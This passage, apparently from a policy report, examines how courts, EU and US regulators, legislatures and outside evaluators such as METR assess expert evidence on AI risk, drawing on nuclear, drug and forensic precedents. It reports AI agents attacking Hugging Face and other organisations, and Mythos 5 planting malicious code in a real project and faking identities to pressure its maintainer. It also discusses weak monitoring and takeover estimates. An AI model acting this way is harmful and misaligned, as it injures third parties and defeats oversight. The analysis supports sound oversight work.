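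Having an academy nominate experts would be better than relying on the judge's friends. A staff member at the National Academy of Sciences gave the selectors in the breast-implant litigation a valuable list of names, although the selectors had no success with other professional bodies. One selector also thought that some scientists would have been more willing to serve if the Academy's research council had asked them instead of a court. But an academy has to choose from the same people, and a court may examine them less closely because the academy chose them. Politicians may also attack the academy's choices, as the fight over the climate chapter in the judges' reference manual shows.

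The breast-implant court mostly relied on experts from outside implant research. Its epidemiologist knew about breast cancer but had not reviewed the research on implants, and the selectors thought such people could assess the studies without having a position to defend. Outside experts could also assess much of the evidence about AI. A statistician can tell whether 1,000 test runs support a developer's claim, and a computer security engineer from a bank can tell whether the developer isolated the model competently. But they might not know how to get the best performance out of a frontier model, or recognise when it was behaving well because the situation looked like a test.

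The parties' experts could supply that knowledge. They could propose tests and instructions for the model, watch the runs and criticise the results, while the outsiders decided which tests to use and counted the outcomes. The outsiders would need few opinions about AI to do this, and either side could repeat their work. Their findings would be much more modest than a prediction about whether AI will end the world, but a judge would have far better reason to trust them.

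## How do regulators use experts when they decide whether an AI model is safe enough?

A regulator can order independent tests of a model without a lawsuit and before the model has harmed anyone. It can also employ its own specialists to read the results, and revise its decision when the model changes. The European Union has gone furthest in writing such powers into law, while American officials still depend mostly on developers' consent.

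### The EU's scientific panel

The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the AI Act against makers of general-purpose models through its AI Office. Article 68 of the Act gives the office a scientific panel of independent experts. In its call for applicants, the European Commission (2025) set the panel's size at 60 and reserved at least four-fifths of the seats for nationals of EU countries and close partners such as Norway and Switzerland. Members serve in a personal capacity and must be independent of every AI provider, take instructions from no one, and declare their interests publicly.

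The European Commission appointed the members on 1 June 2026 for renewable two-year terms, according to *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, a guide to the panel. The members have nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an Irish researcher on AI risk, as chair. Most members work in universities. The Commission lists ten from outside the EU and its partners, including the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The nationality rule has a drawback, because many of the people who have tested frontier models are American or British, and the panel has only two members from each country.

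Independence from developers is a matter of degree. Panel members Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton used to work for OpenAI, and Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, which has tested OpenAI's models. A rule strict enough to exclude all three would have deprived the panel of much of its first-hand knowledge of how frontier companies work.

### From a suspicion to a recall

The panel's most important power is to send the AI Office a qualified alert under Article 90. It can do so when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU, or that a model is powerful enough to belong in the Act's most strictly regulated class. The alert must describe the facts and give reasons, but it doesn't oblige the Commission to act.

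Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate a model to investigate a risk, particularly after an alert, or to check whether a company is complying when the documents it has requested don't settle the question. The Commission can appoint independent experts from the scientific panel or elsewhere to do the evaluation, and can demand access to the model and its source code. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

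If the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern", Article 93 lets the Commission require the company to reduce the risk. The Commission can also restrict the model's sale or recall it.

Officials need more evidence to impose more severe measures, but they need only a reasoned suspicion to start testing. This is sensible for AI, because the best evidence of danger often comes from tests that nobody outside the company has been able to run. Florida, by contrast, must show that it will probably win its case before a judge will restrict OpenAI.

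### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The summer's incidents gave the Commission its first opportunity to use these powers. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic's Claude hacked three organisations during cybersecurity tests. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that both companies briefed the Commission before the incidents became public.

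On 9 October the scientific panel held a special meeting about loss of control. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that the AI Office then followed the panel's advice and asked Anthropic and OpenAI about their security, outside evaluation and monitoring. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned formal proceedings that month, though they might be delayed until January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

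The Commission does not appear to have received a qualified alert or appointed any experts under Article 92. This is not very surprising, because under the Act compliance checks normally start with a request for documents. The panel has influenced the questions, but no outside expert has yet tested either company's models on the Commission's behalf.

The companies may also argue that the Act doesn't apply. It exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers think this covers the incidents. A Commission official told Punto Informatico that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply once a model gets out of its test environment and affects the EU market. Under this reading, the Act would apply to the attack on Hugging Face. But the Commission could send experts to examine a company's test environment only after a model had gotten out, even though an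 earlier inspection might have prevented the attack.

### What American law asks of outside experts

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law. A company that trains the largest models and has annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including how it uses third parties to assess the risk and its safeguards. With each new frontier model, it must disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. The law seems to allow a company to report that these evaluators did very little, but a false report can cost it up to $1 million.

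New York amended its RAISE Act to follow California's SB 53 closely, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Companies will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California allows 15 days for most incidents. New York is also creating an office for frontier AI inside its financial regulator. If the office hires people who can test models, the state will have some expertise of its own instead of relying on what companies publish.

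Government institutes also test frontier models, but under voluntary agreements. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* describes an example from a joint review by the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic. In July 2026, Mythos 5 was supposed to retrieve protected information from a simulated computer network. After failing, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it. The attack did not succeed.

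Anthropic then replayed the test from a particular point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, while three other models did so in 0 to 13%. The models can be compared because they started from the same point, but the figures do not show how often Mythos 5 would attack someone in an ordinary test. Anthropic had also switched off the safeguards it uses for models on general release. The institute produced the kind of evidence that a licensing body would want, but it had no power to stop a release.

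The US government does have one blunt power over models, which is to impose export controls. In June 2026 it imposed them on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic had to suspend access until the government lifted them later that month. American law exempts export controls from most of the usual requirements for public comment and judicial review, so officials can impose them without publicly hearing from experts on either side.

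### Testimony to legislators

Legislators also hear experts, and Rule 702 does not restrict what those experts say. On 5 October 2026 the New York City Council held a hearing of all 51 members on a package of AI bills. Gioino (2026), in *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control*, reports that Jacob Coxon, who had left Anthropic the month before, testified voluntarily. The council, which rarely issues subpoenas, subpoenaed Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind.

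Coxon said humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI on its current path. Turner put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly one in three. Gioino's account gives no method for either estimate, and a judge might well have excluded both. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not say how large the risk was, so the council had nothing to compare the two estimates with.

The more useful testimony was about things the witnesses knew from their work or that others could check. Kokotajlo said that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had "reasonable-looking scores on their alignment evaluations" beforehand. If that is right, a law should not treat a good score on such an evaluation as enough to prove a model safe. Turner said he had given Google 25 pages of proposed contract terms and oversight measures for a Pentagon deal, and that the company signed the deal while two executives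 were still considering his proposals. His account is ordinary evidence of how a company makes decisions, and the council could ask the executives for their side.

A legislature can reasonably act on weaker evidence than a court, because it makes general rules and can repeal them. But the council heard no cross-examination by an opposing party, and its three former insiders were all critics of the companies they had left.

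### Who would decide under the federal proposals

The main bill before Congress is the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who could license private organisations to assess developers. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

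In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, describes it as a variation on the FRONTIER Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. The Next Web reported that evaluators would not need a licence under the bill, and that the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Nathan Calvin, a safety advocate, complained that the court requirement set an enormously high bar. Anthropic's Dario Amodei replied that some of the things Calvin had complained about, including the draft, could have been handled better.

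Amodei published his own outline the next month. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier.

| Proposal | Who would assess the developer | Who could stop a model | On what proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Private organisations licensed by the government | The commerce secretary | The secretary finds an imminent catastrophic risk |
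| Anthropic's leaked draft | Evaluators who need no licence | A court, at the government's request | The government shows the court an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Amodei's outline | Outside testers, auditors and evaluators inside the company | The government | None for a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days; the proof needed to block training would depend on the final law |

The waiting period would apply before a much stronger model could help to build the next one. Nobody would have to prove that the model was dangerous. Experts would still have to decide whether it was "much stronger", but they could use tests to do that and wouldn't need to agree about the risk of extinction.

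None of these is close to becoming law. In September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a possible floor vote in December. Unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January. Democrats will then control both chambers, but it is still unclear what form AI legislation will take, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Amodei's outline got a chilly reception outside Anthropic, according to Terry (2026) in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*.

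### How the burden creates a contest of experts

The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's leaked draft both use the test of imminent catastrophic risk, but they differ in who must be convinced that the risk exists. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary would weigh the evidence and act, and a company that objected would presumably have to persuade a court that the decision was unlawful. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to persuade a court before it could act.

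The government would then need expert witnesses, and the developer would hire its own. The developer's lawyers would ask the judge to exclude the government's forecast because it had no error rate. The government would also carry the burden of proof while knowing less about the model than the developer did, which is the situation in which hearing opposing experts works least well.

Suppose the government's expert puts the chance of a catastrophe in the next year at 5%, the developer's expert puts it at 0.01%, and the judge, unable to choose between them, averages their estimates to get about 2.5%. If the statute requires the government to prove that a catastrophe will probably happen, the government loses. If it requires proof of a risk above 1%, the government wins, but only because the judge averaged the estimates. If the developer had to prove that the risk was below 1% to get a licence,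 the same evidence would keep the model off the market. A bill that specifies only "imminent catastrophic risk" leaves the judge to decide how much risk is too much, which is a question for legislators.

A decent argument for the higher bar is that an official who can halt a company's research on their own judgement can also use that power to punish a political opponent, and Anthropic has had serious disputes with the government this year. A judge is a useful check on that. But the law could provide this check without leaving the model unrestricted in the meantime, for example by letting officials impose a short hold that expires unless a court extends it.

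### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Outside review already happens without any of these laws. The nonprofit METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the danger from its own systems. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for the work, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

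Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses the danger that its models are misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend. The report is structured much like a safety case. Anthropic claims that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they conceal, and very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere. Other claims concern whether monitoring and other safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if a model were misaligned. Anthropic concluded that the risk was low, up from "very low" in its previous report, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

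*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's view on 20 October. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put much less weight on the alignment training and safeguards, so their agreement is a poor guide to the next model's risk. An argument for safety that depends on what a model can't do weakens with every improvement, and Anthropic would then need much better evidence that the training and safeguards work.

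They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. Because they had only the report, they could not check Anthropic's account against its logs or repeat its tests.

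A reviewer in this position can find a gap in an argument but can't confirm the facts behind it, so the reviewers' criticisms are stronger evidence than their agreement. If Anthropic cited the review in court as proof that its models were safe, an opposing lawyer could fairly ask whether the reviewers had sufficient facts for that opinion, as Rule 702 requires. Their criticism that the report didn't support its conclusion would be harder to dismiss, because another expert could check it by reading the report.

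Some earlier reviews had gone deeper. In March, METR (2026) saw non-public passages of another Anthropic report and got answers to more than two dozen questions. METR had far more access in its next project, in which four of its researchers spent 11 weeks using internal data and staff interviews to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but says it is plausible that those models had crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

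This time Anthropic did redact material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR had used its better access to check Anthropic's claims, but the redactions prevented anyone else from checking the claims METR made in its report. A court could let opposing experts see the evidence under a protective order, and a regulator could have its own staff read it.

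Anthropic has begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially. Amodei has compared such evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place in banks. Karpf objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank examiners are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. Karpf is right about enforcement, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) adds that companies still decide how much access evaluators get. METR's reviews have nevertheless given the public information about Anthropic's evidence that Anthropic's own reports did not include.

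### Nuclear licensing boards

The United States has used specialists as judges in nuclear licensing since 1962. An Atomic Safety and Licensing Board normally has one lawyer and two technical members, such as a nuclear engineer and an environmental scientist. It hears objections to a licence, and its members can question both sides' experts and check their calculations. An objector must first produce facts or expert opinion that show a real dispute, but at the hearing the applicant must prove that the plant meets the safety rules.

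The best illustration is a dispute over Private Fuel Storage, a company that wanted to keep spent nuclear fuel in the Utah desert. F-16 fighters regularly flew past the site, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had decided that the yearly chance of a dangerous crash must be below one in a million. Both sides started from the same formula:

yearly chance of a crash on the site = flights per year × crash rate per mile × area of the site ÷ width of the flight path

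They used a crash rate of about 2.7 per 100 million miles and an effective area of about 0.134 square miles. The company then multiplied the result by 14.5%, arguing that pilots would steer away from the site in the other 85.5% of crashes.

| | Company | Board, 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Flights per year | 5,870 | 7,040 |
| Width of the flight path | 10 miles | 6 miles |
| Share of crashes in which the pilot would not steer away | 14.5% | 100% |
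| Yearly chance of a crash on the site | About 0.3 in a million | About 4.3 in a million |

The board's estimate was about 14 times the company's, and a factor of seven came from the assumption about pilots. The board was not persuaded that a pilot in a failing aircraft would reliably avoid the site, so the company had not met the limit. Two years later, after hearing evidence about whether a crash would break open a storage cask, the board found by two votes to one that the chance of a release was below one in a million, with one of the technical members dissenting.

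A board like this could be very useful for AI, because its technical members could identify which assumption made two experts' escape rates differ, as they did with the pilots. But the Utah board had a numerical limit, a long record of F-16 crashes and a formula that both sides accepted, and no one has any of these for catastrophic loss of control. AI models also change quickly, while a reactor or a storage cask stays much the same for decades. The Utah case took nearly nine years from application to licence, and a developer would have replaced its model many times in that period.

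Technical judges don't refuse many licences either. In 1984 a board refused an operating licence to the nearly finished Byron plant in Illinois because it doubted the quality of the construction. It was the first refusal of its kind, and the plant got its licence after further hearings. Refusals may have been rare because the boards were too lenient, or because applicants fixed most problems before a hearing.

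### Drug advisory committees

Before some difficult decisions about a drug, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) seeks advice from a committee of outside doctors, statisticians and others. The manufacturer and the FDA's own reviewers present the evidence, usually in public. The committee then votes on specific questions, such as whether the drug's benefits outweigh its risks, but the FDA does not have to follow the vote.

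The FDA usually follows its advisory committees' advice. C. Joseph Ross Daval and colleagues found in 2023 that the agency's decisions matched 262 of 298 committee votes on drugs between 2010 and 2021, or 88%. It approved the drug after 97% of favourable votes, but withheld approval after only 67% of unfavourable ones. In an earlier study, Audrey Zhang and colleagues counted a wider range of recommendations from 2008 to 2015 and found that the FDA departed from 22% of them, mostly by being more cautious than the committee. The two results probably differ partly because Daval and colleagues counted later approvals of drugs the FDA had first turned down.

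These rates measure agreement, not accuracy. The FDA and its committees see the same trials and can make the same mistake. When they disagree, the public can at least see what advice the agency rejected. In November 2020 a committee considered aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, and none of its 11 voting members thought the one favourable trial was strong enough evidence that the drug worked. The FDA approved it seven months later, based instead on its effect on a protein in the brain, and three committee members resigned. The manufacturer discontinued the drug in 2024.

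An AI committee could use the same procedure, but it would have much less evidence to review. A drug company must give the FDA detailed data from controlled trials, and agency statisticians can reanalyse them. METR's October reviewers had only the company's own account. A drug trial also measures the outcome that matters, such as deaths or strokes, in people similar to those who will take the drug. Researchers can run comparable trials of whether a model helps novices in a laboratory, but not of whether it will permanently escape human control, so on that question a committee would be voting on a forecast.

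### What courts leave to the agency

A developer that loses before a regulator will usually go to court, where American judges give the agency's technical judgement a good deal of respect. In Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council (1983), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a Nuclear Regulatory Commission rule that told licensing boards to assume permanently stored nuclear waste would have no significant effect on the environment. The commission had admitted that this was uncertain. The Court reasoned that the commission was making predictions "at the frontiers of science" and that a court reviewing such predictions must generally be "at its most deferential".

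The agency still has to show its reasoning. A court can overturn a decision if the agency ignored an important part of the problem or gave an explanation that contradicted the evidence. EU judges take a similar approach. In Pfizer Animal Health v Council (2002), they let the EU ban an antibiotic in animal feed even though its scientific committee had found no immediate risk. But they said an institution that rejects such a committee's opinion must give reasons of at least the same scientific level. A court may well expect similar reasons if the Commission dismisses a qualified alert.

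Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo (2024) reduced a different kind of deference. For forty years, courts had accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. It kept deferential review of an agency's factual findings and accepted that Congress can still give an agency discretion, for instance by letting it define a statutory term.

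Suppose the FRONTIER Act passes and the commerce secretary halts a training run because government tests suggest a 2% chance that the model will escape and cause mass casualties within six months. If the developer argues that 2% over six months isn't an "imminent catastrophic risk", the judge will interpret those words without deferring to the secretary. If the developer argues that the tests exaggerate the danger, the judge will mostly ask whether the secretary considered the objection and answered it sensibly. The developer would therefore have a much better chance with the first argument. Congress could prevent most of that dispute by setting a numerical threshold in the statute or telling the secretary to set one.

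Anthropic's leaked draft would remove most of this deference, because there would be no agency decision to defer to. The government's scientists would be witnesses for one side, and the judge would have to make the prediction.

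## What happens when untested expert opinion decides a case, and what prevents it?

A judge who has to make such a prediction may rely on an untested opinion. Other judges may then cite the ruling instead of examining the method themselves, which can spread the harm to other cases. American criminal courts did this with forensic evidence for decades, and the results are unusually well documented.

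### How one ruling becomes many

*Judging Firearms Evidence and the Rule 702 Amendments* (2023) traces a century of rulings on whether an examiner can tell which gun fired a bullet. In 1923 the Illinois Supreme Court called a police officer's claim that he could do this "preposterous". Other courts soon became more trusting, largely because of Calvin Goddard, an army major who had founded a private crime laboratory. In Evans v. Commonwealth, Goddard testified that he had needed only one test to identify the defendant's pistol. Kentucky's highest court allowed this as the opinion of an ordinary witness, not an expert. Judges elsewhere still treated Evans as a leading authority, and by the 1970s and 1980s they often cited it without further discussion. They expected examiners to have training and credentials but didn't ask how often trained examiners were right.

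Forty rulings that cite Evans contain no more evidence about the method than Evans does. Law professor Sara Gordon (2025) attributes this partly to information cascades, in which people copy earlier decisions instead of using their own information. Judges have a legitimate reason to do this, since following precedent is part of their job. In 2005 Judge Nancy Gertner noted that a firearms examiner had no database and relied mainly on subjective judgement. She still admitted most of the testimony because every court since *Daubert* had done so, but she barred the claim that no other gun in the world could have fired the shots. In 2020 a New Jersey appeals court upheld the use of bite-mark evidence and noted that no American court had ever excluded it, according to the National Institute of Justice's *Post-PCAST Court Decisions Assessing the Admissibility of Forensic Science Evidence*.

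An AI case could start a similar chain. The judge who let Stuart Russell testify about AI's risks did not examine his method in her written reasons, but a lawyer can still cite her order as if she had found the method reliable.

### The FBI's hair examiners

At a 1980 murder trial in Washington, an FBI analyst testified about hairs from the killer's stocking mask. Apart from this testimony and an informant, prosecutors had little evidence against the defendant, Santae Tribble, according to *Bad Hair*. Tribble spent 28 years in prison. DNA tests eventually showed that none of the hairs were his and that one came from a dog.

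After several such cases, the FBI reviewed its examiners' old testimony. By March 2015 it had found 268 trials in which hair evidence counted against the defendant, and examiners had made erroneous statements in 257 of them (96%), according to *Microscopic Hair Comparison Analysis Review Project*, a page by NACDL, the criminal defence lawyers' association that took part in the review. At least 35 of the defendants had been sentenced to death, and the errors affected 33 of those cases. Nine of these defendants had since been executed, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *FBI Acknowledges Flawed Forensic Testimony Affected At Least 32 Death Penalty Cases*. By 2018 the review covered 484 cases and had found errors in 93% of them.

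*Microscopic Hair Comparison Analysis and Convicting the Innocent* (Cole, Weinstock Paredes and colleagues, 2023) describes three kinds of error that hair examiners made. Some said a hair came from one particular person, some gave a probability with no data behind it, and some offered their long experience as proof of accuracy. An AI expert could easily make the same errors, for example by telling a judge that in ten years of testing models, no system with these safeguards has ever escaped.

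The 96% is the share of trials with overstated testimony, not the share of wrong matches. When FBI researchers used DNA to recheck 80 hairs that examiners had linked to someone under the microscope, nine (about 11%) came from a different person. The technique therefore had some value, but jurors heard it described as almost never wrong. Cole and colleagues count at least 129 people wrongly convicted partly on hair evidence. Many of these cases involved state and local examiners, and the FBI had trained hundreds or thousands of them.

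### The reports of 2009 and 2016

In 2009, the research arm of the National Academies published the first broad scientific review of forensic techniques. It assessed how far each technique rested on a reliable scientific method and how far it depended on human interpretation that error or bias could affect. According to the National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), the review concluded that no technique except DNA analysis had been rigorously shown to link evidence to a specific person or source with a high degree of certainty.

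The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) followed in 2016 with *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts*. PCAST wanted studies in which examiners judge realistic samples and the organisers know the right answers. Most firearms studies had instead let examiners work by elimination, which PCAST compared to solving a Sudoku puzzle. It found only one properly designed firearms study, in which examiners declared a false match in about 1% of comparisons.

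Even that figure depends on how researchers count "inconclusive" answers. Suppose an examiner compares 1,000 pairs of bullets from different guns, wrongly declares 10 matches and calls 600 pairs inconclusive. The error rate is 1% of all comparisons, but 2.5% of the 400 that the examiner answered. PCAST recommended the second calculation. An AI developer could similarly lower its reported failure rate by counting ambiguous test runs as successes.

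Courts changed slowly. Defendants challenged firearms evidence much more often after 2016 and mostly lost, though many judges limited what examiners could say. In 2019 Judge Todd Edelman in Washington heard from research scientists as well as firearms examiners, then allowed the government's expert to say only that the gun could not be excluded as the source. More recently, courts have cited better studies published since 2016 as a reason to admit the testimony. Courts should rely on such studies, but these came about a century after judges began sending people to prison on this evidence. The National Academies now warn judges that many of the rulings they might cite predate the critical reports.

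### Benzene and the wait for a number

Courts can also do harm by demanding evidence that nobody has yet. Benzene, an industrial solvent and an ingredient of petrol, causes leukaemia. In 1977 US government researchers reported that workers who had made rubber film in Ohio in the 1940s had died of leukaemia at least five times as often as expected. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the workplace regulator, issued an emergency rule cutting the legal limit from 10 parts per million of air to 1, but a federal appeals court blocked it before it took effect. OSHA held hearings and issued a permanent rule in 1978. The same court struck that rule down, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1980 by five votes to four.

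OSHA's evidence of harm came mainly from people who had breathed more benzene than the existing limit allowed, and it had little data on lower doses. It reasoned that no level of a cancer-causing chemical was known to be safe, so the limit should be as low as industry could manage. OSHA said the data were too poor to estimate how many lives a lower limit would save, but an industry witness estimated that it would prevent about two deaths every six years. The Court's lead opinion faulted OSHA for not first finding a significant risk at the existing limit, and Justice Thurgood Marshall objected that this put the burden of medical uncertainty on the workers.

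Researchers later reconstructed how much benzene each of the Ohio workers had breathed. Their study, published in 1987, found that the risk of leukaemia rose steeply with the dose. That September, OSHA adopted the limit of 1 part per million that the courts had rejected. It estimated that a working lifetime at the old limit would cause about 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers, compared with about 10 at the new one. In 1989 William Nicholson and Philip Landrigan estimated that the delay would eventually cause between 30 and 490 deaths.

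The courts were only partly responsible for this. OSHA took seven more years to issue a new rule after the Supreme Court's decision, even though the Court had said the agency didn't need scientific certainty. The justices had also asked a sensible question, which scientists could later answer. But workers meanwhile kept breathing benzene at the old limit because the judges treated the lack of an estimate as a reason to leave that limit in place.

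The contrast with the hair cases is rather disturbing. The FBI's examiners claimed more than they knew and judges admitted their evidence, while OSHA acknowledged what it didn't know and lost. An AI researcher who honestly tells a court that the data can't support a probability may similarly do worse than one who makes up a figure. If a court waits for better data on how models behave outside tests, those data may come from another attack.

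### What each error costs in an AI case

Suppose a state asks a judge to halt a new model for three months. If the model is safe, the halt wastes $5 billion. If it is dangerous and the judge lets the developer release it, its attacks do $45 billion of damage. If p is the chance that the model is dangerous, a halt costs an average of (1 − p) × $5 billion, and allowing release costs an average of p × $45 billion. The two are equal when p is 10%.

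| Actual chance that the model is dangerous | Average cost of halting | Average cost of allowing | Better decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $4.9 billion | $0.9 billion | Allow |
| 10% | $4.5 billion | $4.5 billion | Either |
| 20% | $4 billion | $9 billion | Halt |

If the true chance is 2% and an alarmist expert persuades the judge that it is 20%, the mistake costs $4 billion on average. If the true chance is 20% and a complacent expert persuades the judge that it is 2%, the mistake costs $5 billion. An expert who wrongly said 5% instead of 2% would do no harm, because both figures are on the same side of the threshold. The judge should therefore test an opinion hardest when the parties' estimates fall on opposite sides of it.

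Some harms of a halt are harder to measure. People who would have benefited from a delayed medical tool never find out, so nobody sues on their behalf, whereas the victims of an attack are easy to identify. A needless halt may also make judges sceptical of the next warning, which could be correct. Still, judges can later lift a halt, which is a good argument for a short one when the possible harm is a catastrophe that can't be undone, but a weak argument for one with no end date.

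### Experts who relied on chatbots

Experts on AI can make mistakes in their own field. In 2024 Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, filed a declaration by Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies misinformation, in defense of a state law against election deepfakes. Hancock had used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to help draft it. The declaration cited two academic articles that did not exist and gave the wrong authors for a third. The opposing lawyers noticed, and Hancock admitted the errors.

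On 10 January 2025, the judge in *Kohls v. Ellison*, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, excluded Hancock's declaration and refused to accept a corrected one. She accepted that the mistake was innocent and that his main points might be accurate, but wrote that citing false sources "shatters his credibility with this Court". Hancock normally used software to check his citations when he wrote for journals, but hadn't done so for the declaration, which he signed under penalty of perjury.

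The exclusion did not change the immediate result. The judge still refused to block the law, as Goldman (2025) explains in *Court Denies Preliminary Injunction Against Minnesota's Anti-"Deepfakes" Law*. She also kept a declaration by the state's other expert, Jevin West, without a full reliability review, because the rules are looser before trial. The case shows that an opponent can catch an invented article with a few minutes' search of a library catalogue. It is much weaker evidence that an opponent would catch an opinion whose citations are all real but whose reasoning is wrong.

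Other experts have made similar mistakes. In Washington State, a lawyer conceded that two AI tools had produced false citations in expert reports she had helped prepare, according to NWSidebar's *Federal Court Excludes Expert for AI ‘Hallucinated’ Citations* (2026). The federal judge found that the false citations made the expert's opinions inherently unreliable under Rule 702.

One embarrassing case was a 2026 Texas trial over a factory explosion in Houston that killed three people. The manufacturer 3M hired an engineer named Autenrieth, who was not an AI specialist, to defend its conduct. Autenrieth gave ChatGPT the instruction that became the title of 404 Media's *'Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault'*. The claimants' lawyers said that ChatGPT had produced more than 80% of Autenrieth's report, according to CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* (2026). They found a clue to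 its use in 14,000 pages of documents they received the day before questioning Autenrieth, then obtained about 350 pages of chats. At trial they called Autenrieth as their own witness. Scarinci Hollenbeck's *How Expert Witness AI Use Ends Up In Discovery* (2026) reports that the jury awarded $61.5 million and put 30% of the fault on 3M. It is unclear how much the chats affected the verdict, since the claimants also alleged that 3M had failed to service the factory's gas detectors properly.

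Using a chatbot does not automatically disqualify an expert. A federal court in New York allowed testimony from an expert who had asked ChatGPT about the design of an axe after finishing his report, according to Winston & Strawn's *EDNY Allows Expert’s Use of ChatGPT to Confirm Alternative Design*. His case was different because he had already reached his opinion by other means and the other side could see what he had asked.

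### Outcomes without a ruling

Most civil cases settle, so an expert's opinion can determine who pays without any judge examining it. Suppose a developer faces a $2 billion claim and its lawyers see a 5% chance that a jury will believe the claimant's expert. If a trial would cost the developer $20 million, it should be willing to pay up to $120 million to settle, even if it is sure the expert is wrong.

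This happened on a large scale with breast implants. The manufacturers agreed to a settlement of about $4.25 billion in 1994, four years before the court's neutral panel found no basis for the claims of serious disease. One of them, Dow Corning, filed for bankruptcy in 1995. Implants did rupture and cause local injuries, so part of the money compensated real harm. A settlement can also hide a danger, because a developer with damaging test results can pay claimants to keep quiet, and other customers never learn of the fault.

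Insurers act on expert opinion too. If one adviser puts the yearly chance of a $1 billion loss at 0.1% and another at 2%, the expected yearly loss is $1 million or $20 million, and the premium changes accordingly. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for harm from generative AI. A hospital that loses its cover may stop using a model even if no court has found the model unsafe. Insurers have good reason to be accurate, because overcharging drives customers away and undercharging loses money. But they learn mainly from past claims, and there have been none for an AI catastrophe.

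Repetition also gives an opinion undue influence. Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI goes very badly began as a remark and is now in the nonprofits' complaint. Journalists quote the complaint, and another lawyer can quote the journalists. A judge who sees the figure in five filings might think five specialists agree, when only one person made the estimate. Anyone who cites such a number in court should have to say who first produced it and how.

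### Plans filed before the tests

One remedy is to make experts write down their methods and predictions before they see any results. An expert who plans to measure how often a model escapes would record the model version, the instructions, the number of runs, the definition of an escape, and what result would change their mind. They could not then run 20 tests and report only the best one, or redefine an escape after seeing the logs.

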